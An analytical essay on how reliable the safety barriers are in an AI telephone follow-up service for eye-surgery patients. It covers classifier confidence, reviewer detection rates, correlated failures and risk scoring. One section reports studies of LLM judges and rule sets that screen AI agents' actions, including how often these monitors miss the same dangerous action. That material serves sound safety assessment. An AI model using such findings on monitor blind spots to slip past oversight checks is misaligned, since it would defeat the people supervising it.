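Aftab looked at this problem in a symptom checker built with the same software framework as Hinata. One user typed "1" to choose abdominal pain, and the classifier chose flashing lights with a confidence of 0.51. Across the test, many correct classifications had a confidence below 0.7, while several wrong ones were above 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 would have let those errors through, and one of 0.7 would have sent many correct classifications to a reviewer.

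The prototype had only about 15 to 20 training examples per category, so a mature product may separate right from wrong answers much better. A confidence of just over 0.5 is also not very high. But the developers of any product can make the same comparison, and a hospital could reasonably ask to see it before relying on a confidence threshold.

### An experiment with entropy

Aftab then tried a better measure of uncertainty on a different classifier, which assigned short medical utterances to 25 symptoms, such as back pain or blurry vision. Aftab trained the classifier on 5,661 utterances and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection, plus 1,000 unrelated to medicine.

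The entropy figures in the discussion of the insulin agent came from this experiment. Its method, repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off, is called Monte Carlo dropout. If the network has learned a sentence well, the remaining parts should still give the same answer each time. If the sentence is unfamiliar, the answers should vary between runs. Averaging the scores from all runs gives one probability p for each symptom, and entropy measures how widely those probabilities are spread:

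entropy = −sum of p × ln(p) over all symptoms

With three symptoms, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, while three equal probabilities have an entropy of 1.10.

In the ten examples that Aftab prints, the highest entropy for a medical sentence is 0.51, for a patient who feels strange and has vertigo in the morning. The lowest for an unrelated sentence is 1.06, for "am i connected to wifi", which the classifier labelled as feeling cold. A threshold between these two values would separate all ten examples correctly, but Aftab did not set one or count how many of the 2,000 utterances it would misplace. Although average entropy was far higher for the unrelated utterances, the two groups could still overlap.

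The experiment provides much less evidence about the errors that matter most for review, in which a patient describes a real symptom and the classifier records something else. The classifier got 99.4% of the medical test utterances right, so it made six such errors. Three of the six were descriptions of stomach ache, according to the per-symptom results. Aftab does not report the entropy of these six errors. Even if all six had been above the threshold, the exact 95% interval for f would have a lower bound of 54%.

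In one of the printed examples, the classifier labelled "i feel a burning sensation in my shoulder muscle" as muscle pain with an entropy of only 0.055, although shoulder pain was also among the 25 categories and a clinician could reasonably have chosen either. Low entropy means that the runs gave similar results, but they can all make the same mistake because they come from a network trained on the same examples.

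An assessor could easily make the mistake of using 90% as f, because Hinata is required to detect out-of-scope utterances with at least that accuracy. That requirement concerns utterances that fit no category, whereas most dangerous misses probably come from patients who answer the question in words that the classifier misreads. Using 90% would bring the calculated coverage to 0.905 and reduce the calculated number of missed patients from 14 to about 4.

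The people who knew Hinata best were aware that its confidence could be misleading. The technical stakeholder told Aftab that even an answer with more than 95% confidence was "not guaranteed" to be right, and described the ultimate fallback as "there's a human in the loop somewhere". The medical director wanted a safe fallback for ambiguous answers. Neither fallback helps if the software confidently misclassifies an answer and the call is not in the sample.

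### How many errors reviewers notice

The assumed detection rate of 90% may be much too high. Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors research centre at the American hospital group MedStar Health, has described simulations in which physicians replied to patients' messages using AI-written drafts. When the draft contained an error, 75% of the physicians missed it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). A detection rate of 25% would leave 18 of the 20 patients missed under selective review, and 15 if clinicians reviewed every call.

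Ratwani gave this figure in a talk, without giving the number of physicians or the kinds of errors. The physicians were trying to answer a patient, which is a different job from looking for mistakes. A reviewer who only has to decide whether a caller mentioned any of five symptoms has an easier task. But Ratwani's explanation is that people are generally bad at watching for occasional errors, and that applies to call reviewers too.

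*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the AI-written drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. This is some reassurance that clinicians read the drafts, but it doesn't show that they catch the errors, since they can shorten a draft or change its tone and still leave a wrong statement in place.

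Hazard logs seldom address this uncertainty. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, a report by the British medical device regulator (MHRA) on a February 2025 workshop, notes that even experienced reviewers may miss errors made by language models. Participants also criticised current risk frameworks for not accounting for how well users detect such errors. The report supports asking for a value for d, but it can't supply one because it summarises expert opinion and contains no measured detection rates.

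Two effects could lower the detection rate. The first is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for its errors. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. Reviewers of calls may resist wrong suggestions better, because a complaint such as "my eye hurts" is easier to classify than a mammogram.

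The second effect is that people often overlook what they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

In the running calculation, the 900 calls under review contain 6.7 misses, or one in about 134. A clinician who reviews ten calls a day would encounter one every two to three weeks. If misses this rare led to the same 30% failure rate, d would be 0.70 and 15 patients would remain missed. Listening to a call differs from searching an image, and a clinician who cares about the patients may stay more alert than a laboratory volunteer, but the effect still seems likely to be in the same direction. It should also be worse for the random sample, where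 only one call in about 570 contains a miss, than for the uncertain calls, where one in 83 does.

### Whether a second reviewer helps

Hinata uses two reviewers. If each notices 90% of misses, independently of the other, together they notice 1 − 0.10 × 0.10 = 99%. If each notices only 25%, together they notice 1 − 0.75 × 0.75 = 44%.

Hospitals have long used a similar check, in which a second nurse verifies a drug before the first one gives it. In 2016, trained observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses and specified that the second nurse must check independently, without hearing the first nurse's answer.

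Nurses carried out a full double-check for 94% of those doses, but only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. In the others, the first nurse told the second something about what to expect, such as the name of the drug. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes.

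For other doses the check was optional, and nurses chose to do it about a quarter of the time. Among these doses, the odds of an error were 29% lower with a check (95% interval 5% to 46%). Nurses may have asked for a check when they were unsure, which is when a second opinion is most useful, or the nurses who asked may have been more careful. So few checks were independent that the observations can't show how well independent checks work, but they do show that a detailed policy may not produce them.

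Even so, there is a little evidence that a second person can help. In an earlier simulation with planted errors, 7 of 21 pairs of nurses who were told to double-check found the errors, compared with 2 of 22 pairs who were told to use a single check. But the groups were small, and two thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors.

Whether a hospital should pay for a second reviewer depends on how good the first one is. A second review of all 900 calls takes 75 hours. The hospital could instead use those hours to review another 900 randomly chosen calls once. The table shows how many more patients each option would find.

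| Detection rate of one reviewer | Second, independent reviewer | 900 more calls, one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 0.4 |

If its reviewers are good, the hospital should review more calls rather than review the selected calls twice. A second review is better when reviewers are poor, as long as the second reviewer works independently. A second reviewer who sees the first one's verdict and mostly agrees with it may find almost nobody in the extra 75 hours.

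### Where review works best

People can still judge a phone call well. In the first British study of Dora, ophthalmologists could judge answers that the software failed to hear or understand. People can also recognise a complaint that the software has no category for. When a user told Aftab's symptom checker "I'm worried about some eye discomfort", it asked about flashing lights, recorded the answer "no" and never returned to the discomfort. Almost anyone reading that conversation would see that the software had missed the complaint.

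Such errors suggest ways to select calls without relying on the classifier's confidence. A hospital could review every call in which the patient repeated an answer, interrupted the software or said much more than "yes" or "no". Some of these patients may have tried to report something that the software didn't record. These rules will also produce false alarms, so the hospital should compare them with a random draw, as it should a confidence threshold.

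Reviewers can also do harm if they are allowed to overrule a correct referral. One failure mode Aftab lists for Hinata is a supervisor who enters invalid or premature input and overrides the software's recommendation. This has happened with Dora in routine use, when a person cleared a patient whom the software had rightly flagged.

Review can lose its benefit if reviewers wrongly clear even a small share of the classifier's correct flags. In the running calculation, the classifier correctly flags 900 patients. If reviewers wrongly cleared 1% of them, 9 patients would lose their referral, more than the 6 patients whom the classifier missed and review catches. Clinicians still have to clear false alarms, but they can phone the patient first. For calls that the classifier passed, the hospital can let reviewers add a referral but never remove one.

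The order in which reviewers see information also matters. Hinata's safety requirements call for a screen that shows the patient's transcribed words alongside the software's interpretation. Aftab also recommends locking the input fields until the software's summary is ready, so that supervisors can't enter a decision too early. Both are sensible precautions against hasty decisions, but they let reviewers see the software's answer before giving their own, much like the second nurse who hears the name of the drug. It would be better to keep the fields locked until the reviewer has heard the call, and to show the summary only after the reviewer has entered a judgement on each symptom. If the reviewer's judgement differs from the summary, someone can phone the patient.

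Reviewers should also listen to the recording where possible, because a transcript can contain the same mistake that misled the classifier. Hinata's reviewers use the audio "if needed", and only with the patient's consent, but they have no reason to think they need it when the transcript clearly reads "no pain". Listening takes longer than reading, so a hospital may have to choose between listening to fewer calls and reading more transcripts. Reviewers could listen only to the patient's answers to the five symptom questions, but they would then miss anything the patient mentioned elsewhere.

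Finally, a hospital can add test errors to the queue. Staff take old calls in which a patient clearly reported a symptom, change the software's record to "no symptom" and mix the calls in with the real ones. Airport security uses the same idea when it projects images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. Adding 50 test calls to the 900 under review would add about four hours of work and raise the share of calls with an error from 0.7% to 6%, which may help reviewers stay alert. The test errors have to be as subtle as the real misses, or the measured detection rate will be too high. If reviewers find 45 of the 50, the exact 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is 78% to 97%, which would rule out a rate as low as the 25% in Ratwani's simulations.

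## When barriers fail together

Aftab reports that the group assessing Hinata's risk of a missed referral rated it "low" partly because the system has "multiple, independent safety barriers". Selective review has already raised the running calculation from 2 missed patients to 14, but that figure still assumes the barriers are independent. Barriers can fail together for two reasons. They may share a component, such as a speech recogniser, so that one fault affects them all. Even without a shared component, they may all be more likely to fail on the same patients.

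### What Hinata's barriers share

During a Hinata call, a speech recogniser turns the patient's answer into text, and the intent classifier interprets it. Dialogue software records a value for each of the five symptoms, and Hinata reads back a summary for the patient to confirm. Reviewers see the transcript next to the classifier's interpretation.

| Shared part | Classifier | Confirmation | Human review |
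|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's account | Source of every answer | The same patient judges the summary | Same words, on screen or in the recording |
| Telephone line | Carries the answer | Carries the summary and the reply | The recording contains the same noise |
| Speech recogniser | Supplies the text | Supplies the text of the reply | Supplies the transcript |
| Intent classifier | Is the barrier | Decides whether the reply means "yes" | Its confidence helps select the calls |

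The confirmation step also relies on the classifier. Aftab's requirements call for at least 20 distinct training utterances for each symptom and for an intent named "extract patient-agreement". If the classifier misreads "sore", the same classifier must then interpret the patient's reply to the confirmation question, which might be "yes, well, apart from the soreness".

According to Aftab's hazard analysis, a transcription error also reaches the supervisor's dashboard, where the supervisor enters the patient's symptoms based on the displayed text. The supervisor's entry takes priority over the software's result in the final decision. When both are based on the same wrong transcript, their agreement looks like a successful check.

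The safety case treats speech recognition, understanding, decision-making and response generation as functionally independent. They may be independent in the sense that each does a separate job, but each stage works on the output of the one before. Aftab's own list of failure causes includes errors that spread from recognition and classification into the dialogue, and the hazard analysis describes the language-understanding stage as a "common failure point".

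Patients who play down their symptoms are difficult for all three barriers even if every component works as designed, so replacing components would not help with these patients.

### Why difficult cases defeat the product rule

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the system adopts the majority's output. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, the NASA researchers Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out how shared difficulty affects this method and asked when the versions fail independently. They imagined a large population of programmers who could write the program. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of them whose version would fail on it, so θ measures how difficult the input is.

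Suppose a company picks two of these programmers at random. On a given input, both versions fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), because the choice of one programmer has no effect on the choice of the other. To get the probability over all inputs, one averages that square, weighting each input by how often it occurs. Writing E for the average:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single version, so an assessor would calculate the probability of two versions failing together as (E[θ])². The variance of θ is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Otherwise, the versions fail together more often than this product, even though the programmers never spoke to each other, because one failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes a second failure more likely.

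The same formula applies to barriers that find the same patients difficult. In this invented example, each barrier misses 10% of patients overall, but it misses 5% of the 900 who describe their symptoms clearly and 55% of the 100 who do not:

| Number of barriers | Patients missed if difficulty were uniform | Patients missed with varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 32.5 |
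| 3 | 1 | 16.8 |

The third barrier only halves the number of missed patients, although the product rule predicts a tenfold reduction. Nearly all of the 16.8 missed patients are among the 100 who describe their symptoms unclearly.

Varying difficulty also affects how a hospital should combine the judgements of several reviewers. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 25% chance of noticing a difficult miss. If they decide by majority vote, they will catch it only 16% of the time, which is worse than using one reviewer. If any one of them can refer the patient, the chance rises to 58%. Majority voting suits systems that need a single output, but it is a poor way to catch rare dangerous cases.

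### How different designs can offset it

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller relaxed this in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which lets developers use deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and the joint failure probability becomes:

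P(both fail) = E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance replaces the variance, and unlike a variance it can be negative. In the example with 900 clear and 100 unclear patients, two barriers with the same weak spot both miss 32.5 patients. If the second barrier is instead weak on a different 100 patients, both miss 7.5, fewer than the 10 expected if they failed independently. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reaches a similar conclusion for components whose failure rates vary with the operating environment, such as the noise level on a telephone line.

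Using two different methods helps on average even when the covariance is positive. Since (θA − θB)² cannot be negative, E[θA × θB] is never larger than the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the average of two pairs that each use one method twice. Mixing methods may not make up for a bad barrier, however, because a pair that uses a much better method twice could still fail together less often than the mixed pair.

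For the telephone service, this favours barriers with different weaknesses. A classifier has trouble with words missing from its training data, while a clinician understands them but may lose concentration. Clinician review could then catch more of the classifier's misses than it would if the two barriers failed independently. That advantage disappears if the clinician reads only the software's summary, because the summary leaves out the unusual words.

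### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at two American universities the specification of a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson ran the resulting 27 programs on one million simulated inputs and compared their outputs with those of an extensively tested reference program.

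Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed on the same input in 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such tests. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

The published counts imply that an average pair of programs failed together on about 13 tests in a million, some 36 times as often as multiplying their failure rates would predict. A single program failed on about 700 tests in a million on average, so adding a second program still helped greatly, though less than multiplication would suggest.

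The programmers shared a specification and a supplied function for comparing numbers, but they wrote the rest separately. When Knight and Leveson asked them which parts had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar, which fits the idea of shared difficulty.

The experiment was limited to one problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson also counted any discrepancy among 241 results as a failure, although only the launch decision was a true output, so some joint failures may not have affected that decision. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the statements about their work were inaccurate. One experiment cannot supply a correction factor for other systems, but a tenfold excess is still good evidence against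 assuming that programs fail independently just because two teams worked apart.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption that failures are independent in extremely reliable software, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments. The barriers in telephone follow-up fail much more often, so a hospital that tests enough difficult calls should be able to observe joint failures directly.

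### Putting a number on common causes

Without data on joint failures, engineers often use a beta factor. It is the fraction β of a component's failures that come from a common cause, which also disables the other components. For two similar components that each fail with probability p:

P(both fail) ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

If p is 0.1 and β is 0.1, the result is 0.018, not quite twice the 0.01 that multiplication gives. If better components reduce p to 0.01 and β stays the same, the result is about 0.0011, eleven times the product. A common cause therefore matters more when the individual components are more reliable. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, uses β values of roughly 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. These values come from experience with hardware and are little help in estimating how often a classifier and a patient fail together.

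A related formula works with the probability γ of the common cause itself. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed safety architecture for generative AI, assumes that every barrier may fail when the cause is present and that barriers fail independently when it is absent. If ε1, ε2 and ε3 are upper limits on the failure probabilities in the cause's absence, then:

Pr(joint miss) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε1 × ε2 × ε3

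Leaving out the factor (1 − γ) gives a simpler and slightly higher limit, γ plus the product of the failure probabilities. If a common cause affects 30 of the 1,000 patients with a red-flag symptom and the failure probabilities are the original 10%, 20% and 10%, the limit is 0.03 + 0.002 = 0.032, or 32 patients. A fourth barrier exposed to the same cause could lower the limit to 30 at best. To guarantee no more than 2 missed patients with this limit, the hospital would have to show that the common cause affects no more than 2 in 1,000.

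Both formulas divide cases too neatly. Some patients are slightly harder to classify than others for no identifiable reason, and Eckhardt and Lee's result implies that this variation alone raises the joint miss rate. An assessor who has estimated γ therefore still needs a reason to multiply the remaining miss probabilities.

Nuclear regulators deal with the uncertainty by limiting how reliable a company may claim its safety systems are. In its *Safety Assessment Principles*, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation generally rejects claims that common-cause failure will occur less than once in 100,000 demands. It considers this the lowest rate that data and analysis can support for a simple system, and it may set the limit at one in 10,000 or one in 1,000 for a complex or novel one. Nuclear regulators from several countries have also agreed to treat with extreme caution any claim that a single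 software-based system has a failure probability below one in 10,000.

None of these limits would affect the telephone service, because even the optimistic estimate of 2 missed patients in 1,000 is higher than all of them. But assessors could still set a minimum failure probability for the whole set of barriers before they multiply anything. They would have to base that minimum on evidence about patients and speech recognition, since the nuclear figures apply to different equipment.

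### Measured errors in AI systems

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks on AI agents miss the same action. AI agents are programs that can act on a computer, and the checks assess each action before the agent carries it out. Yang compared a set of fixed rules with several language models acting as judges, using 560 actions that the checks should have blocked.

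| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Predicted joint misses | Observed joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rule set and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

Eslamimehr gives an exact relation between two barriers' joint miss rate and the correlation ρ of their misses:

Pr(both miss) = ε1 × ε2 + ρ × √(ε1 × (1 − ε1) × ε2 × (1 − ε2))

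For the two judges, this gives a correlation of about 0.43. Yang also converts joint miss rates into an equivalent number of independent checks. If g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates, that number is:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

The two judges together are equivalent to about 1.3 independent checks, and the rule set with one judge to about 2.1. The second figure is slightly above 2 because there were fewer joint misses than predicted. But there were only seven, so the true rate of joint misses could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang formally tested for independence and concluded that it "was not established" for any pairing of rules with a judge.

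Using judges from different companies did not clearly help. Pairs that included one judge from another company did better at first, but that judge's data was poorly recorded, and it often referred cases to a human. Yang later added a judge from a third company and kept better records. That judge's errors overlapped with the others' about as much as errors overlapped between judges from the same company.

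A check can also improve without improving the whole system. An extra set of rules lowered the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting a referral to a human as a miss), but it caught nothing that three judges together had let through. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in theory, where debugging makes individual versions more reliable but may make them less diverse. For the telephone service, retraining the classifier on cases that reviewers already catch would raise its recall but might not save any more patients.

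The near-independence of rules and judges may not carry over to new situations. Developers used one of Yang's three collections of test actions to tune the rules and another to add missing rules. On the third, the rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions. Rules that match particular words could also fail when patients use unfamiliar expressions. Yang did not test deliberate attempts to get past the checks, but cataract patients have no reason to make them.

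Other research suggests that similar errors are common across language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable.

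The 60% figure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It does not measure how often both are wrong, so an assessor cannot enter it in a hazard log as a joint miss rate. When the only question is whether a patient has pain, two models that both miss it always give the same wrong answer. Still, the finding weakens the case for using a second language model as an independent check on the first.

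Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that N-version programming used to be expensive, and that people have begun to experiment with it again because language models make programs cheap to produce. If the same model writes all the versions, they may well share more errors than the students' programs did.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) raise the same concern about methods for making advanced AI systems safe. Their comparison of seven methods suggests that many have the same weaknesses, though the analysis is theoretical and does not measure failure rates.

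### Readers who use a computer aid

The closest evidence on a clinician working with a classifier comes from breast screening, where computer aids mark suspicious areas on a mammogram and a trained reader decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (2003), Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi treated the reader and the computer as two diverse components and analysed them with the same kind of difficulty model. A cancer may be hard for both to detect. The computer's output can also change how well the reader performs, which cannot happen between two programs that run separately.

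Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) looked for that second effect in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. About 20 readers assessed a set of mammograms with the computer's marks, and a similar number assessed it without them. The set contained unusually many cancers that the computer had missed. For cancers without any mark, readers who saw the computer's output made the right decision 21% of the time, compared with 46% for those who didn't.

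Even without the computer's help, readers missed more than half of the cancers that the computer missed, which points to cases that are hard for both. Readers' detection rate fell from 46% without the computer to 21% with it. This drop points to automation bias, although the two groups were made up of different people, so some of the gap may reflect differences between them. An assessor who multiplied the computer's miss rate by readers' detection rate without the computer would overlook the drop.

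Average results can hide the effect. In a 2013 reanalysis of an earlier study, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues examined the decisions of 50 readers on 180 mammograms, with and without computer support. For the 44 less discriminating readers, the aid raised sensitivity on relatively easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most discriminating readers, it lowered sensitivity on difficult cancers by 14.5 percentage points (95% interval 3.4 to 25.7). Six readers and 15 difficult cancers are a small sample from which to draw a general rule. But a hospital that tests its reviewers only on easy cases could conclude that the software helps them even if it makes them worse at difficult ones.

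### The second correction to the running calculation

To add a shared cause to the running calculation, assume that 30 of the classifier's 100 misses involve patients who describe their symptoms vaguely. Confirmation fails for 60% of these patients, and reviewers notice the problem in only 30% of these patients' calls that they review. For the other 70 misses, the original rates of 20% and 90% still apply. Review coverage stays at 33.5% for both groups. All these values are assumed.

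| | Vague description | Other misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by the classifier | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Still missed after confirmation | 18 | 14 | 32 |
| Chance that review finds the patient | 0.335 × 0.30 = 10% | 0.335 × 0.90 = 30% | – |
| Still missed after review | 16.2 | 9.8 | 26 |

About 26 patients are missed, compared with 2 in the original calculation and 14 after the correction for selective review. Almost two thirds of them are among the 30 patients with vague descriptions. A pure common cause that defeated every barrier would leave all 30 without a referral and raise the total to about 40.

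The shared cause adds 12 missed patients whether or not the hospital reviews every call. The total rises from 2 to 14 with full review and from 14 to 26 with selective review. Dependence causes a much larger relative increase in the better service, the one with full review, where it multiplies the number of missed patients by seven.

The estimate of 14 missed patients was much too low, mainly because it used the later barriers' failure rates for ordinary cases, and the cases the classifier misses are harder. Among the classifier's 100 misses, confirmation fails for 32%, and reviewers would notice an average of 72% if they saw every call. Multiplying these averages gives 100 × 0.32 × (1 − 0.335 × 0.72) ≈ 24 missed patients, close to the correct 26.

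### A misclassified pedestrian

Barriers can also depend on each other because designers weaken one when they expect another to compensate. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019.

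The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle and then switched several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing. Each time the category changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it failed to detect that she was moving into the car's lane. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

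Several barriers could still have prevented the death or made the impact less severe:

| Barrier | Why it did not help |
|---|---|
| Emergency response of the test software | Uber had programmed a one-second delay to avoid reactions to false alarms |
| The car's factory-fitted automatic braking | Uber had switched it off while its own software drove, partly to avoid conflicts between the two systems |
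| Operator | She was looking down at her phone for most of the last six seconds |
| Second operator | Uber had changed from two operators per car to one in late 2017 |
| Checks on operators | Uber had video from inside its cars but rarely reviewed it |

The manufacturer, Volvo, later simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a favourable result, but its simulations suggest that a working barrier was available.

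The failures were connected, although the misclassification did not make the operator look at her phone. Uber relied on her to make up for the delay and the disabled brakes, but had little in place to make sure she was watching. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It also criticised the company for doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that nearly always works.

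A hospital could make the same mistake more gradually. It might reduce its review sample because the classifier has high recall, and then accept a less sensitive classifier because clinicians review the calls. Each decision relies on a barrier that the other weakens. To prevent this, the hospital can record in the hazard log which barriers each decision relies on, and reassess the other barriers when one changes.

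### Designs that reduce dependence

The simplest change to the telephone service would be to let patients confirm each symptom by pressing a key. A keypress bypasses both the speech recogniser and the intent classifier, so neither can turn a patient's "no" into a "yes". Patients would still have to listen to the statement and notice if it was wrong. If this lowered the confirmation step's failure rate for the 30 difficult patients from 60% to 20%, the number of missed patients in the running calculation would fall from 26 to about 15. That seems optimistic for patients who give vague descriptions, and some older patients may find the keypad hard to use during a call.

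A second speech recogniser could protect against transcription errors. Aftab suggests one and recommends using whichever transcript has the higher confidence score. That helps when one service breaks down, but the transcript with the higher score could still be wrong. It would be safer to compare the transcripts and send the call to a clinician when they differ on a symptom. Two recognisers trained on similar speech may both make errors with the same accent, so the developers would have to measure how often both are wrong together.

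Fixed rules could also run alongside the classifier and flag a call whenever the transcript contains words such as "sore", "gritty" or "cobwebs". Yang's results give some reason to expect these rules and a language model to make different mistakes. The rules would still depend on the transcript, and they would flag harmless sentences such as "it was sore before the operation". Because any barrier can refer a patient, false alarms from separate barriers add up even when the barriers rarely miss the same case.

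The hospital can also select calls for review using information from outside the conversation, such as a surgical complication or a previous retinal detachment. Patients with these histories are at higher risk regardless of how well they describe their symptoms, and this method selects their calls even when the classifier's confidence is high.

Patients who give a misleading account of their symptoms need a barrier that does not rely on that account. An eye examination can find inflammation that the patient has not noticed, but it takes up much of the staff time that the calls were supposed to save. A hospital could reserve early examinations for high-risk patients and those whose answers are still vague after a second question. Everyone else still has the leaflet on when to call for help as a safeguard after the software clears them.

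## What evidence a low rating needs

In the running calculation, about 26 of 1,000 patients with a red-flag symptom now go without a referral. The figure was only 2 under the earlier assumptions that the barriers were independent and that clinicians reviewed every call. This difference matters to a hospital if it changes the likelihood rating. The NHS safety case scale can't show whether it does, because it has no numerical threshold for "low", but some hospitals use scales that have one.

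### From a miss rate to a score

Several NHS trusts score their risks with a matrix from the former National Patient Safety Agency (NPSA). An assessor scores the consequence and the likelihood from 1 to 5 each, then multiplies the two scores. Long-term disability counts as a "major" consequence, which scores 4. NPSA's *Model matrix* defines the likelihood levels only in words, from "rare" to "almost certain", and lets each trust adapt them. United Lincolnshire Hospitals' *Risk Scoring Guide* (2018) attaches percentages to its five levels: below 0.1%, 0.1–1%, 1–10%, 10–50% and above 50%.

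The table applies these percentages to the running calculation and classes a missed referral as a major event. All the miss rates are based on assumed inputs.

| Assumptions | Patients missed | Rate per patient with a symptom | Score | Rate per call | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent barriers, every call reviewed | 2 | 0.2% | 8 | 0.02% | 4 |
| Selective review | 14 | 1.4% | 12 | 0.14% | 8 |
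| Selective review and a shared cause | 26 | 2.6% | 12 | 0.26% | 8 |
| The same, with no credit for confirmation | 76 | 7.6% | 12 | 0.76% | 8 |

The corrections raise the likelihood by one level, whichever rate the assessor uses. The correction for selective review is enough on its own. The shared cause then nearly doubles the number of missed patients, and removing the credit for confirmation nearly triples it, but neither changes the score.

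The choice of denominator also moves the likelihood by one level. Nine in ten callers have no red-flag symptom to miss, so the miss rate per call is a tenth of the rate per patient with such a symptom. An assessor who replaced the optimistic 0.2% per patient with the corrected 0.26% per call would get the same score of 8, and someone reading the log would not see that the estimated miss rate per patient had risen thirteenfold.

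Whether a risk scores 8 or 12 can affect who hears about it. The NPSA grades both scores as "high risk". But under University Hospitals Sussex's *Risk Management Policy* (2023), the Trust Management Committee reviews risks that score 12 or more, and any with the worst consequence score. In Gloucestershire Hospitals' *Risk Rating Score Guide* (2023), a safety risk that scores 8 stays with the division, while one that scores 12 goes to the whole trust.

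Strictly, the NPSA asks for the likelihood of the consequence, which here is disability, not a missed referral. If one in five missed patients came to harm, the corrected rate per patient would fall from 2.6% to 0.52% and the score from 12 to 8. An assessor may make that reduction but needs evidence for the one-in-five figure, as they would for any barrier.

The Lincolnshire guide also describes each likelihood level by the state of the barriers. The lowest level is "No gaps in control. Well managed", and the next is "some gaps in control". An assessor who has just listed three barriers could choose the lowest level on that basis without estimating a probability, and the only evidence that the barriers work would then be that they exist.

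### How the same service gets different ratings

Gloucestershire's percentages are much higher than Lincolnshire's. "Unlikely" means a chance of 6–20%, and "possible" means 21–50%. A miss rate of 2.6% falls below "unlikely", so it counts as "rare", which gives a major hazard a score of 4.

The same guide also describes the levels by how often the event recurs. If the service makes 10,000 calls a year, it misses 26 patients, or one every two weeks. That matches "likely", which covers events that recur weekly to fortnightly, and gives a score of 16. An assessor who follows the guide can therefore score the same service 4 or 16.

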